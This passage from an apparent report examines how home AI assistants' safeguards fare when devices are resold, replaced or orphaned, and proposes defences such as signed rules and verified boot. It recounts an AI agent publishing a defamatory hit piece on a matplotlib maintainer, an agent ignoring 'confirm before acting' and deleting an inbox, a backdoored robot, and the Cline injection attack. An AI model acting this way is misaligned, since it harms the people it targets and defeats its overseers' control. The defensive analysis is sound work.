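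It is hard for the model to tell when suspicion is justified. Anthropic gives several reasons for a model to be slow to act on its own judgement, and they all apply here. The model often has little context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it into acting. The man who bought the family's assistant has a new voice and a new address, and he urgently wants to remove the old confirmation phone, but the same would be true of a thief. A receipt sent as text or a picture would prove little, because a thief can forge either.

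Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 home systems change hands, 980 by sale and 20 by theft, and that the model stops working whenever it detects those three signs together. If the signs occur in 90% of thefts and 60% of sales, the model locks out 18 thieves and 588 lawful buyers. About 97% of the people locked out own the device, and some of them may use wheelchairs and depend on it to open their doors.

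The response would also give outsiders a new way to cause trouble. A former partner who persuaded the assistant that its owner had stolen it could leave the owner without a working lock. A careful thief could copy the weights to his own computer and start the model with a made-up description of the household, so the model would have no sign that anything had changed.

It makes more sense to train the model to judge the act. Refusing to let in an unknown visitor while a child is alone protects the child from both a thief and a careless lawful owner, and the model doesn't have to work out who paid for the device. Proof of a sale should come from outside the conversation, for instance from the family releasing the system through the maker. A trained response to theft would be stored in the same weights as every other refusal, so it might stop a thief who only wants to use the system, but a thief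 willing to retrain the model could probably remove it.

### Replacing the whole model

All these defences work only if the new owner keeps the model. He can instead download a different one and change the setting that selects which model the assistant uses. This requires no training or harmful examples, and much less skill. The lock, the payment account and the instruction files stay as they were, but the refusals trained into the old model are gone.

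The replacement model may refuse few harmful requests. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harm score of 0.64 before any tampering. The buyer could also choose, perhaps unknowingly, a model that someone else has altered. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who trains a model for an ordinary task, accidentally weakens its safeguards and then publishes it. Any number of homes could then use that model. Filtered pretraining has the same limit, since keeping dangerous biology out of one model's training offers no protection once the owner replaces it with a model that learned that material.

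How easily the buyer can replace the model depends on the device. A self-run agent that exchanges text with its model can use many different models. A robot's model is probably harder to replace, because the model that moves its arm has to suit that robot's joints and cameras. But if a separate language model decides what the arm should do, the buyer might replace only the language model.

To prevent someone from replacing the model, a maker needs a safeguard outside the weights, such as a check on the model file at start-up or hardware that confirms which model is running. Such a safeguard would also stop a buyer from installing a more careful model after the maker has stopped updating the old one.

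## What happens when the system changes hands

The man who bought the family's assistant may delete its written rules or retrain its model. The couple who sold it may also leave something behind, such as a rule they altered or an account that still controls the lock. If the maker goes out of business, someone else has to supply the rules that used to come from its servers. A careless seller or a bankrupt maker can put the buyer at risk, along with anyone who lives with him.

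### What sellers left on 86 speakers

Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir, security researchers at Northeastern University, studied what people hand over when they sell a smart speaker. Giese and Noubir (2021), in *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, describe 86 used Echo Dots that they bought on eBay and at flea markets between July 2019 and November 2020. According to the counts in their table, the sellers had reset 24 of the speakers and had not reset 57, and nobody had ever used the other five. (Their text puts the share without a reset at 61%, but 57 of 86 is 66%.)

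All 13 speakers that sellers listed as broken still held their owners' data. Most had only a faulty power supply or connector, which prevented the owner from starting a reset but left the memory intact.

Some sellers may have thought they had reset a speaker when they hadn't. To reset it, the owner had to hold down a button for 25 seconds. After 10 to 15 seconds the light ring turned orange, which looked like the start of a reset but only meant that the Wi-Fi settings had opened. Anyone who let go at that point and unplugged the speaker had erased nothing. Giese and Noubir made this mistake themselves.

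A proper reset didn't erase everything either. Flash memory wears out, so its controller writes each changed file to a fresh area and marks the old area as free without clearing it immediately. A reset formats the storage, but old copies can stay in the chip for hours or longer, and a seller who unplugs the speaker to pack it interrupts the clearing. In their own test speakers, Giese and Noubir found between 22 and 37 copies of the file with the Wi-Fi name and password. They also recovered traces from speakers that sellers had reset, though this took specialist work on the memory chip.

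To find out what a smart speaker could still do if it wasn't reset, researchers set up six new ones with test accounts and used them for several weeks. They then took a speaker to a different place and connected it to a network that imitated the old one, and it came online without any new set-up. When they asked "Who am I?", it gave the previous owner's name. It controlled the smart-home devices on the account, placed orders and reported delivery dates, and it could read any linked calendar or contact list. It wouldn't state the owner's address, but its answers about nearby grocery stores narrowed the location to about 150 metres. The owner received no email or app notice. The Alexa app logged the requests, but a voice command could delete them.

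For legal and ethical reasons, Giese and Noubir did not try this on the speakers they had bought. Some of the 57 sellers may have removed the speaker from their account without resetting it, so the number of speakers that would still have given access to an account is unknown.

If the couple in the invented household connect a new front door lock at their home abroad to their old account, the speaker in the buyer's flat may be able to open it, unless the lock also requires a code.

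The Echo Dot's design would also have let a seller tamper with settings. Verified boot checked the operating system at every start, but the device neither encrypted the part of its memory that held user data nor protected it against changes. If a home assistant kept its household rules in similarly unprotected memory, it would still start normally after a seller rewrote them.

### Access that outlasts the sale

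Resetting a speaker and removing it from an account are separate operations. If an Echo Dot was offline during its reset, Amazon's servers received no notice of it, and the speaker stayed tied to the seller's account until the seller removed it in the app or on the website. Giese and Noubir consider this case rare, since most people reset a speaker at home, where it is online.

A leftover tie to the seller can also work against the buyer. A seller whose account still lists a speaker can see it in her app, and if the account lists a lock or a camera, she may be able to open the buyer's door or watch his hall. With a self-run agent, the tie can be a single line in the list of accounts allowed to message it. If the couple's phone number remains on that list, they can give orders to the assistant in the man's home. He may not notice, because the assistant behaves normally with him.

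What a previous owner leaves on a device can reach the buyer by accident. The Tom's Guide article *Giving Away a Smart Home Device* reports on a talk in which Giese described a broken robot vacuum whose previous owner had reset only the Wi-Fi. After Giese set it up as a new user, the app still showed maps of the previous owner's home.

Amazon reproduced the Echo Dot findings, confirmed that they applied to newer models, and was still working on a fix when the study appeared. Giese and Noubir recommended encrypting the user data with a key kept in the processor's trusted execution environment. A reset then only has to destroy the key to make every leftover copy unreadable. Giese had already found one robot vacuum whose reset worked this way. Encryption isn't a complete answer, since he and Noubir got into an encrypted Xiaomi speaker through a flaw in its firmware. It also protects only what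 is stored on the device, so destroying the key doesn't remove the seller's account from the maker's servers.

### Moxie, a robot that lost its maker

Moxie was a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, which the American company Embodied launched in 2020 and sold for $799. It told stories, played games and chatted about the child's day, using both guided conversation and a large language model. It sent speech to a cloud service for transcription.

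Embodied (2024) advertised that its Moxie robot had a filter, KidFilter, that redirected children away from unsafe topics. An Axios reporter who tested Moxie for about a week with their 11-year-old son found that it would talk about hard feelings, but put off sensitive subjects and told him to speak to a trusted adult (*Moxie is an AI robot offering kids a supportive companion*, 2024).

In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie robot to stop working, probably within days, and offered no refunds. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally.

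Some of its former engineers then set out to do much of that. According to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*, their plan, made public on 20 December, was to write a server program, OpenMoxie, for owners to run on a computer at home. OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* quotes Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, as saying that owners would be able to "modify her capabilities to better suit your needs".

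Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install one last software update before the company's servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. A robot without that update could not use OpenMoxie. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die* suggests that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to finish the set-up. A used Moxie's abilities therefore depend partly on whether an earlier owner switched it on in the few weeks before the servers closed.

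The same newsletter reports the collapse of Aldebaran, which made the Nao robots that Vanderelst and Winfield used in their shell game.

### Who sets Moxie's rules now

Whoever runs the OpenMoxie server has most of the control over the robot, according to a copy of the instructions published as DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*. Now that the parent app is gone, that person uses a web page to set the robot's schedule, exclude activities the child dislikes and write new conversations. The server uses OpenAI's models for speech recognition and open-ended chat, through an account that the owner pays for.

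The content rules now come from several places. Many of Embodied's scripted activities still work, and they reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. The home server supplies the instructions for free conversation, which the owner can change. OpenAI's models also refuse some requests, and the owner can't edit those refusals. The project's instructions don't mention a replacement for KidFilter. The program may still contain some filter for children, but its code is public, so a skilled owner could remove it.

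KidFilter can be missing without anyone having tampered with it, because it presumably ran on Embodied's servers and stopped working when they shut down. Embodied also disclaimed responsibility for what followed, offering no support or security guarantee and leaving owners to make sure that their use complied with the law. A careful parent may choose better rules for her own child than a company would, but one who only wants the robot to talk again may not realise that she is now responsible for filtering its conversation.

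If the owner sells the robot with the small computer that runs its server, the buyer's child will hear the conversations the previous family wrote, whether those were jokes about the dog or something unsuitable for a five-year-old. If the owner keeps the computer, the robot arrives without a server, and the buyer has to choose the rules himself.

He may now have another option. Moxie Robots, founded in 2025 according to its *About Us* page, says it has acquired the rights to Moxie and is gradually reactivating old robots for $39 a month. The company promises age-appropriate content, requires a parent's verified consent, and invites parents to adjust the robot's behaviour by writing to it in the app. Its robots can't yet recognise faces and respond as if the speaker were the child on the account, so a visiting five-year-old niece may get conversation meant for a ten-year-old boy. Two robots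 that look the same in an advertisement can therefore run under different rules, one under a start-up's and the other under those on a stranger's home server.

### Two designs for detecting or proving a new owner

Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rip Moxie* that makers of social robots often plan a person's first days with a robot carefully but give far less attention to the parting. Researchers have proposed ways to design devices to handle a change of owner.

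*chownIoT*, a system by Khan and colleagues, works without the seller's help. The device monitors the name of its Wi-Fi network. A new name may mean a new home, so the device checks the identity of the user and the user's phone. If the old owner has only bought a new router, she identifies herself and keeps using the device. Otherwise the device can begin a change of owner, while encryption protects the previous owner's data. This is useful after a theft, when the owner has had no chance to reset the device.

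But the name of a network is weak evidence of whether the system has changed hands. Anyone can give a network any name, and the Echo Dot experiment relied on an imitation of the owner's network. The name also stays the same when a landlord lets a furnished flat to new tenants with the assistant and router in place.

In *Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, Sakib, Ali and colleagues (2024) propose that owners prove their claim with a digital credential instead of a receipt, since anyone who has the receipt can claim to own the device. Their scheme uses "self-sovereign identity", in which people keep proofs about themselves in a digital wallet instead of relying on an account with a company. An issuer signs a credential stating, for example, that the holder of a certain key owns a certain speaker. The owner stores the credential in her wallet and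 presents it when she wants access. The verifier looks up the issuer's public key on a blockchain, a shared record whose past entries are very hard to change, and uses that key to check the signature.

Sakib and colleagues built a prototype and analysed its security with ProVerif, a program that tests whether an attacker could break a protocol. For the family's assistant, such a credential could show that the couple had agreed to the sale, which a forged receipt could not. It helps less when the owner has died and nobody can open her wallet. Someone then needs the authority to issue a new credential without her, which brings back some of the central control the scheme was meant to avoid.

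Knowing who owns a device also doesn't establish which rules it is running. The man could hold a valid credential for an assistant whose instruction file the couple had rewritten.

### A transfer in six steps

A safe handover has to cover the accounts and rules as well as the data. The order of the steps below matters because a device that goes offline too soon may stay tied to the seller's account, and altered software could copy any new key the buyer gives it.

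1. **Release by the old owner.** While the device is online, the seller removes it from her account, and the maker records that it is free. If she is dead or can't be reached, the maker has to decide on other evidence. Robots Around the House's *How does Moxie’s subscription work*, a forum guide from before the closure, shows how little that evidence might be. A buyer without the seller's login gave Embodied the serial number of his or her Moxie and the email address of a new account, and the company unpaired the robot from its previous owner. The guide mentions no proof of purchase, and a thief could have supplied the same details. A dishonest seller can take the money and withhold the release, or release the device and later report it stolen. A dated record, with a copy for each side, would help to settle such a dispute.

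2. **Erasure.** The device destroys the key to the old owner's data. If the seller is absent, the buyer can usually start the reset himself, but until then he holds her secrets. A broken device may not be able to erase anything. If a dishonest seller has altered the software, it may play the reset animation and keep everything.

3. **Reinstallation of signed software and rules.** The buyer installs the maker's current software, model and standard rules, and the device checks their signatures before it starts. With a self-run agent, he should download the program and the model afresh instead of accepting the seller's folder. An absent seller is no obstacle here. A dishonest one can defeat the step if she has changed the part of the device that does the checking. It also fails when the maker has closed and nobody else can sign an update.

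4. **New keys.** The device creates new secret keys, and the buyer sets new passwords for the assistant, the lock and the robot. This fails with an absent seller if the device demands her old password first. A dishonest seller may have kept copies of the old keys, which remain useful to her until every lock and service rejects them.

5. **New permissions.** The buyer decides who may give orders, what the assistant may spend and which rooms the robot may enter. An absent seller can't explain why she slowed the robot's arm or blocked a room. A dishonest one may offer to leave everything "ready to use", with her own number among the approved accounts. It is safer to discard the old household's settings, but that also discards the rule about strangers and children. The set-up should therefore ask about regular visitors as well as residents, or the man will have no reason to mention his niece.

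6. **Notice to connected services.** The bank, the grocer and the lock's maker cancel the old access and register the new owner. They have to do this themselves, because wiping the speaker doesn't cancel a login token that someone copied from it earlier. If the seller is absent, the bank will probably refuse to discuss her account with the buyer, so he can only disconnect it from his side. A dishonest seller may deliberately leave a camera linked to her phone. The buyer can catch this by checking the list of accounts on each device, provided the device shows him one.

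The hardest choice for a maker is what to do when the seller never releases the device. If only the registered owner can release it, a widow may be locked out of an assistant that her husband registered, but letting anyone who holds the device release it would also let a burglar do so. The maker could send a notice to the old account and wait two weeks before completing the transfer. During that time the assistant could answer questions and let people out of the house, but not make payments or unlock the door from outside. A thief might wait out the two weeks, but the real owner would have a chance to object.

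If the maker goes out of business, someone else has to run the waiting period. Sakib and colleagues describe an earlier protocol by Gunnarsson and colleagues in which a separate "reset server" takes part in the transfer but doesn't know the device's credentials afterwards. An independent body could run such a server for several makers. To restore the rules as well, the body would need a copy of the last signed software and permission to distribute it, which a maker would have to arrange while it was still in business.

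None of the six steps prevents the new owner from changing the rules the next morning. By then, the seller has no access, and the bank and the lock have the new owner's name on file but no record of what he has done to the assistant since.

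## What an altered assistant means for other programs and people

A week after the sale, the man's assistant can open the front door, order groceries and talk to anyone in the flat. The lock accepts its commands because each one carries a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a long string of characters), that only an approved account should hold. The credential shows which account sent the command, but not which rules, if any, the assistant applied first.

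When the family owned the assistant, it refused some requests before they reached the lock. Suppose people asked it to open the door 2,000 times a year, ten of those requests were dangerous, and its rules blocked nine of the ten. The lock then received 1,991 commands a year, one of them dangerous. If the man deletes the rules, the lock receives all 2,000, including the ten dangerous ones. Dangerous commands increase tenfold, but total commands rise by less than half a percent and all of them still carry a valid credential, so someone reading the lock's records would probably notice nothing.

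Stolen credentials cause the same problem. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found that someone who obtains an OpenClaw agent's credentials can pose as its owner and take data out through the connected services in a way that looks like normal traffic (Krebs on Security, 2026). The man who bought the assistant doesn't need to steal credentials, because he enters his own.

### The lock, the bank and the visitor

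The lock's designers assumed that a command from an approved account reflects what someone in the household wants. Once the man has deleted the rule about strangers, the assistant may pass on a request from anyone it can hear, and the lock will open. The lock itself can still check which account sent the command, what time it is, how often the door has opened today, and whether someone has typed a code, but it can't detect that a nine-year-old niece is alone in the flat.

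Requiring a keypad code from anyone coming in from outside would help, because the assistant's command alone would no longer unlock the door. But the man also owns the lock and can switch the requirement off, so his niece is protected only as long as he keeps it on. In a block of flats, the landlord may control the street door's settings instead.

A bank is in a stronger position, since the man can't alter its computers. But if it relies on the assistant to get approval for payments above 50 euros, the altered assistant can send 120 euros without asking anyone, and the bank will assume that somebody approved it. Even if the bank demands confirmation above 50 euros, the assistant could split the order into three payments of 40, so the bank has to add up the payments over a day or a week. It can also compare the shop and the delivery address with earlier orders, and contact the account holder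 through its own app.

Most of the money at risk is the man's own, unless the family forgot to close an account. But if the grocer relied on the assistant to refuse a child's order for beer, the only remaining safeguard is a courier who checks ages at the door.

The visitor has the least information for judging whether the assistant has been altered. A niece or a home carer will probably take the speaker for an ordinary one. She assumes that it answers honestly, that it doesn't keep her conversations for the man to read, and that the robot's arm slows down when she reaches across it. New rules can change any of these behaviors without an outward sign.

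Trying the assistant out for a few minutes proves little, because a model can behave normally until something triggers it. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model that let a single code word make a robot dangerous to people's fingers.

Asking the assistant is no better, because its answer can be false. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a reporter who asked a talking toy whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but a security researcher had a full transcript of their conversation within minutes.

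The visitor's options are mostly physical. She can stay out of the arm's reach, use the microphone's mute switch if there is one, or ask the man to unplug the speaker. She can also ask him what he has changed, but this only helps if he knows and tells the truth.

Other agents may be easier to mislead than the lock, because they accept ordinary language and can act on it. Krebs on Security recounts an early 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed a rogue copy of OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers. The security firm grith.ai compared this to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated.

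A home assistant could pass on authority in the same way. If it books a plumber through the plumber's scheduling agent, that agent should treat the assistant's messages as requests about one appointment. It should not let the assistant read other customers' addresses just because the assistant has a valid credential.

### The matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who turned down an AI agent's code in February 2026, could judge the agent only by its account, crabby-rathbun. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Moth reports in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that the claimed gain was 36% on small benchmarks and that Shambaugh closed the request within 40 minutes.

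The refusal was routine. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to code it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth the effort, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

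The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the project's discussion. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity. To write it, the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it advised readers to "fight back". The agent then published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

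About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a later post in which Shambaugh relays what the agent's operator told him after contacting him anonymously. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

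By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the complaints came in, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

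The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and support free speech. The instructions under the heading "Don't stand down" were to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. The section called "The Only Real Rule" banned being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's training.

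How far the agent acted alone is still disputed. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh's best evidence that the agent acted on its own is its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. He found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. But the operator could still have given a short instruction at the decisive moment. The public records cover only what the agent did on GitHub, and nobody can verify the story of the operator, who is anonymous and has reason to play down his or her part. Willison (2026) mentions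 similar doubts among programmers in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written before the operator came forward.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md includes text inviting the agent to update it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some sentences have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read as if a model wrote them. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited or added others.

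This agent's operator had set it up and was responsible for its configuration, so the incident isn't an example of tampering after a sale. It does show how little an outsider can learn about an agent from its account. Shambaugh could see the submitted code and the agent's public profile, but not its personality file, its model or the person behind it. A buyer could put the same file into a second-hand assistant within a minute, and the assistant would still send the same valid credentials to the services it used.

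Matplotlib's maintainers didn't need to know about that file for their policy to protect the library, because acceptance depended on something they could check. The policy couldn't protect Shambaugh's reputation, since the agent didn't need his permission to publish a blog. The virtual machine didn't protect him either. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, a technology editor, recommending this kind of isolation to anyone who runs OpenClaw. This is good advice for owners, but isolation mainly protects their files from the agent, and other people still have to deal with whatever the agent sends out.

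### When a maker's servers accept too much

A buyer who alters one assistant normally endangers only the people who deal with that one. If the maker's servers have poor checks, he could also endanger people in thousands of other homes.

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. Popular Science reports that his vacuum's credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones and floor maps of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, instead of exploiting it (Fortune, 2026).

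DJI's servers had in effect run only half of the necessary check:

what they checked: the token is genuine

what they needed to check: the token is genuine, and its holder owns this vacuum

Azdoufal's token was genuine, and he hadn't altered anybody's vacuum. A stranger could have looked through the other owners' cameras even if they had kept every setting at its safest. DJI told Popular Science that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. The missing check wouldn't hinder honest owners, because it only turns away people asking for somebody else's device.

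Later that year, Azdoufal found a worse case at Energize Lab, a Chinese company that makes the small talking robots Eilik and Eiliko. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* explains that the robot sends what it hears to servers in Beijing, where a language model writes the reply. Some of those servers didn't require a login, so strangers could read conversations, replace the model and the voice, and rewrite the instructions that governed the robot's personality. The flaw that let anyone change the model received a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10.

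TechSpot, drawing on an investigation by The Verge, reports 13 million accessible conversations and 68,000 active robots, while Cybernews reports 8.3 million conversations and between 61,500 and 68,000 robots active within the past year. Both put the number of children's profiles above 31,000.

In a test on a reporter's own Eiliko, Azdoufal remotely changed the robot's memory and answers. It then called the reporter Martha, falsely said that both of the reporter's parents had been killed in a crash, and insisted that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked. The robot warned against getting into a stranger's car and wouldn't claim that vaccines cause autism. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit and coercive orders. Azdoufal believed that an attacker could make similar changes to every robot at once.

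In this case, most of the ethical control layer was on the maker's servers, so strangers could rewrite it without touching the toy robots. A parent who examined a toy would have found nothing wrong. Even proof of which software the toy was running would not have revealed the change, because the altered instructions were on the servers in Beijing.

The Turkish newspaper report *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta* (Türkiye Gazetesi) says that Energize Lab later apologised, closed outside access and disabled the function for changing answers remotely. The company also suspended the robots' long-term memory, so honest owners lost a feature they had paid for.

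Similar flaws keep turning up. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports in December on Shark vacuums that could command one another, though it considers the practical risk to most British households small for now. A maker can fix such flaws by checking whether the account behind each request is allowed to take that action on that device. That check wouldn't detect a lawful owner who has rewritten his own assistant, because his account has permission to use his own lock.

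### Limits that need no proof of the assistant's software

A lock or a bank can reduce the harm from an altered assistant without identifying the software it runs. The lock or bank has to enforce limits on what the assistant can do, since an altered assistant may ignore any limit left to its own judgement.

#### Narrow permissions that expire

The family may have given the assistant a token that could do anything the lock's app could do, for as long as the lock lasted. A safer token would open the front door only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., could not add new users, and would expire after 12 weeks. A similar permission from the bank might pay one grocer up to 50 euros at a time and 150 euros a week. That puts a ceiling on what an altered assistant can spend:

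largest loss = weekly limit × weeks until someone stops it or the permission expires

The loss is at most 1,800 euros if nobody notices for 12 weeks, and at most 300 euros if the man reads his bank statement after two weeks and cancels the permission.

Limited, expiring permissions inconvenience an honest owner. When his sister arrives at 11 p.m., he has to get up and open the door himself. If the permission expires while he is on holiday, the assistant can't let the cat-sitter in. Reminders help, but an owner who has to renew a dozen permissions every few months may start choosing the broadest and longest ones available.

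#### Human confirmation

A service can hold a serious action until a person approves it, which is safer than relying on an instruction to the agent. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting". According to Krebs on Security, it began deleting the messages in her inbox anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow. If the email service had held every bulk deletion until she approved it, she wouldn't have lost any mail even if the agent ignored her instruction.

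The question also has to reach the person by a route the assistant doesn't control. O'Reilly warned that whoever controls an OpenClaw agent can hide messages from its owner or change them before they appear. An altered assistant could ask the man to approve 20 euros while requesting 200 from the bank, so the bank's own app should show the amount and the recipient.

If the assistant takes 30 small actions a day and asks the man to confirm each one, he faces almost 11,000 questions a year and will soon approve them without reading. If it asks only about new payees, larger payments and opening the door to unknown people, there may be a few questions a week. Even then, the assistant can't buy a train ticket for an owner whose phone battery is flat, because the owner can't confirm the payment. Confirmation also doesn't protect the man's niece from him, because he is the person who confirms.

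#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how often an account can do something. If Yue's email service had allowed an agent to delete only 20 messages an hour, she would have had time to walk to her computer. Such a limit helps against harm that builds up through repetition, but it helps much less with a door, because opening it once can be enough to cause harm.

Rate limits also work badly when accounts are easy to create. Shambaugh worries about one person with a hundred agents, each of which could stay below its own limit. A project or shop can give new accounts less freedom than established ones, but this disadvantages honest newcomers. Someone who has just bought a used assistant is a newcomer to every service it connects to, and may reach the lock's daily limit on moving day while friends are carrying boxes in.

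#### Logs

A log records what each account did and when. It can show the man that his door opened at 3 a.m. while he was asleep, though it doesn't stop the first harmful act. The service should keep the log where the assistant can't edit it, since an altered assistant might erase the record of its own actions. Shambaugh used GitHub's records to reconstruct the agent's 59 hours of activity, even though he had no access to the operator's computer. He couldn't determine from them who had given the orders, because they didn't include the operator's messages.

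Logs take away some of the honest owner's privacy. The lock's log records when he goes to work and who visits him, and a lodger may not want him to have a record of when she comes home. Energize Lab's store of conversations shows what can happen when a company keeps too much data and protects it badly. For most purposes, the lock's maker needs to record only the time, the account and the command, not what someone said to the assistant, and can delete the entries after a few months.

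#### Revocation

Revoking a permission means cancelling it before it expires. This works best when each connection has its own credential, so that the man can cut off the grocer without losing control of the lock. The cancellation must quickly reach every service that accepts the credential. If the lock checks for cancellations only once a day, an altered assistant can keep opening the door until the next check. A lock that checks before every opening avoids this delay, but may lock the man out when the internet is down.

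Someone also has to decide when to revoke the assistant's access. If a bank freezes the account at the first unusual payment, it may be blocking a legitimate purchase, such as a washing machine, which would leave the owner unable to buy groceries until he clears up the mistake. Temporarily suspending payments and remote unlocking, with a quick way to appeal, does less damage than a permanent ban. The owner should always be able to open his door by hand.

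Shambaugh points out that no company can shut down agents that run on free software on people's own computers. He asked the operator to turn off the agent in his case, and it then stopped being active on GitHub. GitHub could have suspended the account, but the operator could have opened another or moved the blog elsewhere.

A visitor never gave the assistant any permission, so she has none to revoke. The closest substitutes are a switch that physically disconnects the microphone and a stop button that cuts power to the robot's arm without going through its software. She can use both without trusting the assistant or its owner. But they take some control away from the owner, since a child can stop the robot mid-task and a burglar can silence a microphone the owner relied on as an alarm.

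## Signed firmware and verified start-up

Banks and lock makers can limit what an altered assistant does, but they can't prevent the alteration. Verified boot is meant to keep an altered system from starting.

### From the fuses to the operating system

Suppose the family's assistant runs on a hub with verified boot. Digi, a company that sells small computers for use inside other products, documents the usual order of checks on a device that runs Android, Google's operating system. On the hub, the start-up would go like this:

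1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the chip's manufacturer built permanently into it. This program loads the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system, together with the maker's public key. It hashes the key, compares the result with the hash that the factory burned into the chip's fuses, and then uses the key to check the bootloader's signature.
2. The bootloader checks the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and a file that describes the hardware.
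3. The kernel starts and checks the rest of the operating system as it reads it from storage.

Each stage of start-up has to check the next, because altered software can't be trusted to check itself. Someone who rewrites the bootloader can also remove the line that checks the kernel, so only a check in the chip can detect the change. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* explains how a widely used bootloader checks Android's partitions (the separate sections of a device's storage), but treats the bootloader's integrity as out of scope. A maker who switches on those checks but forgets the one in the chip leaves a way to bypass them all.

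On the Echo Dots that Giese and Noubir studied, the chain of start-up checks covered the operating system but not the memory that held user data. In a home AI system, the chain must cover more, because much of the ethical control layer is in files that a speaker maker might treat as ordinary data.

### Adding the guard, the rules and the weights

A maker can extend the chain with a short signed list containing a version number and the hash of each important file: the guard model, the program that calls it, the standard rules and the weights. A program that has already been verified checks each file against the list before loading it.

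One signature on the whole list is safer than a separate signature on each file. With separate signatures, the man could combine this year's guard with a rules file from two years ago. Both signatures would be valid, although the maker never released or tested that combination.

The list has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Further training can leave the original weights file untouched and put the changes in a small extra file, which the program adds to the weights when it loads them. A check on the original file alone would miss those changes. The setting that selects the model also needs protection, or the man can leave the approved model on the disk and run another.

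Household rules are harder to protect, because the household has to be able to change them. Nobody wants to ask a company for a new signature every time they close a bedroom to the robot. The maker could keep its own rules in a signed file, let the household edit a second file, and have a verified program apply whichever rule is stricter. For the amount above which a payment requires confirmation, that would be:

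limit in force = min(maker's limit, household's limit)

If the maker's limit is 200 euros and the family's is 50, the assistant asks for confirmation above 50. The man can delete the family's figure, but the limit then rises only to 200. This works for numbers but not for free text such as "don't open to strangers while our daughter is alone", because a program can't reliably tell which of two sentences is stricter. The maker would have to offer rules like that as switches with a fixed meaning.

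### A hash tree for the model file

The weights are too big to check quickly in one piece, because the system would have to hash all of them before using any. A compressed model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 GiB (roughly 4.3 billion bytes), and just reading it from storage that delivers 400 million bytes a second would take about 11 seconds.

A hash tree lets the system check small pieces as it reads them. Linux has a tool for this, which Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes as a read-only check on a storage device. Applied to the model, it first divides the file into blocks of 4 KiB:

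4 GiB / 4 KiB = 2³² / 2¹² = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 blocks

With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash is 32 bytes long, so a 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes. The hashes of the model's blocks therefore fill 8,192 more blocks. The tool then hashes those blocks and repeats the process until only one block is left.

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1,048,576 | 4 GiB |
| First level of hashes | 8,192 | 32 MiB |
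| Second level | 64 | 256 KiB |
| Third level | 1 | 4 KiB |

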